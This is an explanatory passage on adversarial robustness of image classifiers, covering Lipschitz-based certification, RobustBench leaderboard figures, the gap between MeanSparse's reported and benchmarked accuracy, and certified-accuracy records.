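Some networks provide a certificate without sampling. Their designers limit the Lipschitz constant, the most that an output can change per unit of change in the input. If the difference between any two logits can change by at most 1 per unit of L2 distance, an image with a margin of 0.42 keeps its label under any perturbation smaller than 0.42. One ordinary prediction gives this radius, and the guarantee is deterministic.

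### Where the records stand

These are the highest robust accuracies in RobustBench's model collection as of May 2026:

| Dataset | Norm and budget | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy | Year of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 73.71% | 93.68% | 2024 |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 84.97% | 95.54% | 2023 |
| CIFAR-100 | L∞, 8/255 | 42.66% | 75.22% | 2023 |
| ImageNet | L∞, 4/255 | 59.68% | 78.62% | 2023 |

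*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) lists the same leaders for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in L∞, and *Lipschitz Thinking* (October 2026) still treats the first row as the best result. RobustBench generally accepts only networks without randomness, so the table can't include randomised defences that lack a proof.

Bunzel names a different leader for CIFAR-10, with 75.28% under AutoAttack. This network comes from Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, who take a robust network and suppress small variations in its internal features around their mean. RobustBench lists lower figures for their networks:

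| Dataset | Original network | With MeanSparse, as first reported | With MeanSparse, on RobustBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-100 | 42.67% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| ImageNet | 59.56% | 62.12% | 58.92% |

In all three cases, the modified network scores slightly lower than the one it was meant to improve. RobustBench's figures are lower probably because they come from a stronger attack than AutoAttack. Suppressing small variations flattens the network's response, much as rounding does, and could mask the gradient in the same way.

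Bartoldson and colleagues trained the leading CIFAR-10 model on 300 million generated images, with the same budget of 8/255 for every image. Their extrapolation suggests that raising robust accuracy to about 90%, roughly what people achieve on the attacked images, would take around $10^{30}$ operations, about a billion times as many as they used. That much computation is impractical, so further progress has to come from better methods, and adapting the budget to the input could still be one of them.

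The best certified results are for L2. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues reported 71% certified accuracy on ImageNet at a budget of 0.5, using smoothing with a diffusion model. The 2025 paper on covariate shift claims a new record on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

For Lipschitz networks, *LipNeXt* (2026) claims the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at every budget it tests except 108/255 (0.42), where an older network called AOL still leads with 49.0%. Its results without extra data must therefore exceed the earlier 64.8% at 36/255 and 56.4% at 72/255. Generated training images can raise certified accuracy by up to 8 points, according to *Lipschitz Thinking*, but the gain grows only with the logarithm of the number of images.

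The 49.0% is far below the 84.97% that RobustBench lists for L2 at the slightly larger budget of 0.5. The two figures come from different networks, and the RobustBench leader used generated data in training. The 49.0% is also a lower bound on robust accuracy, obtained by certification, while the 84.97% is an upper bound, obtained by attack.
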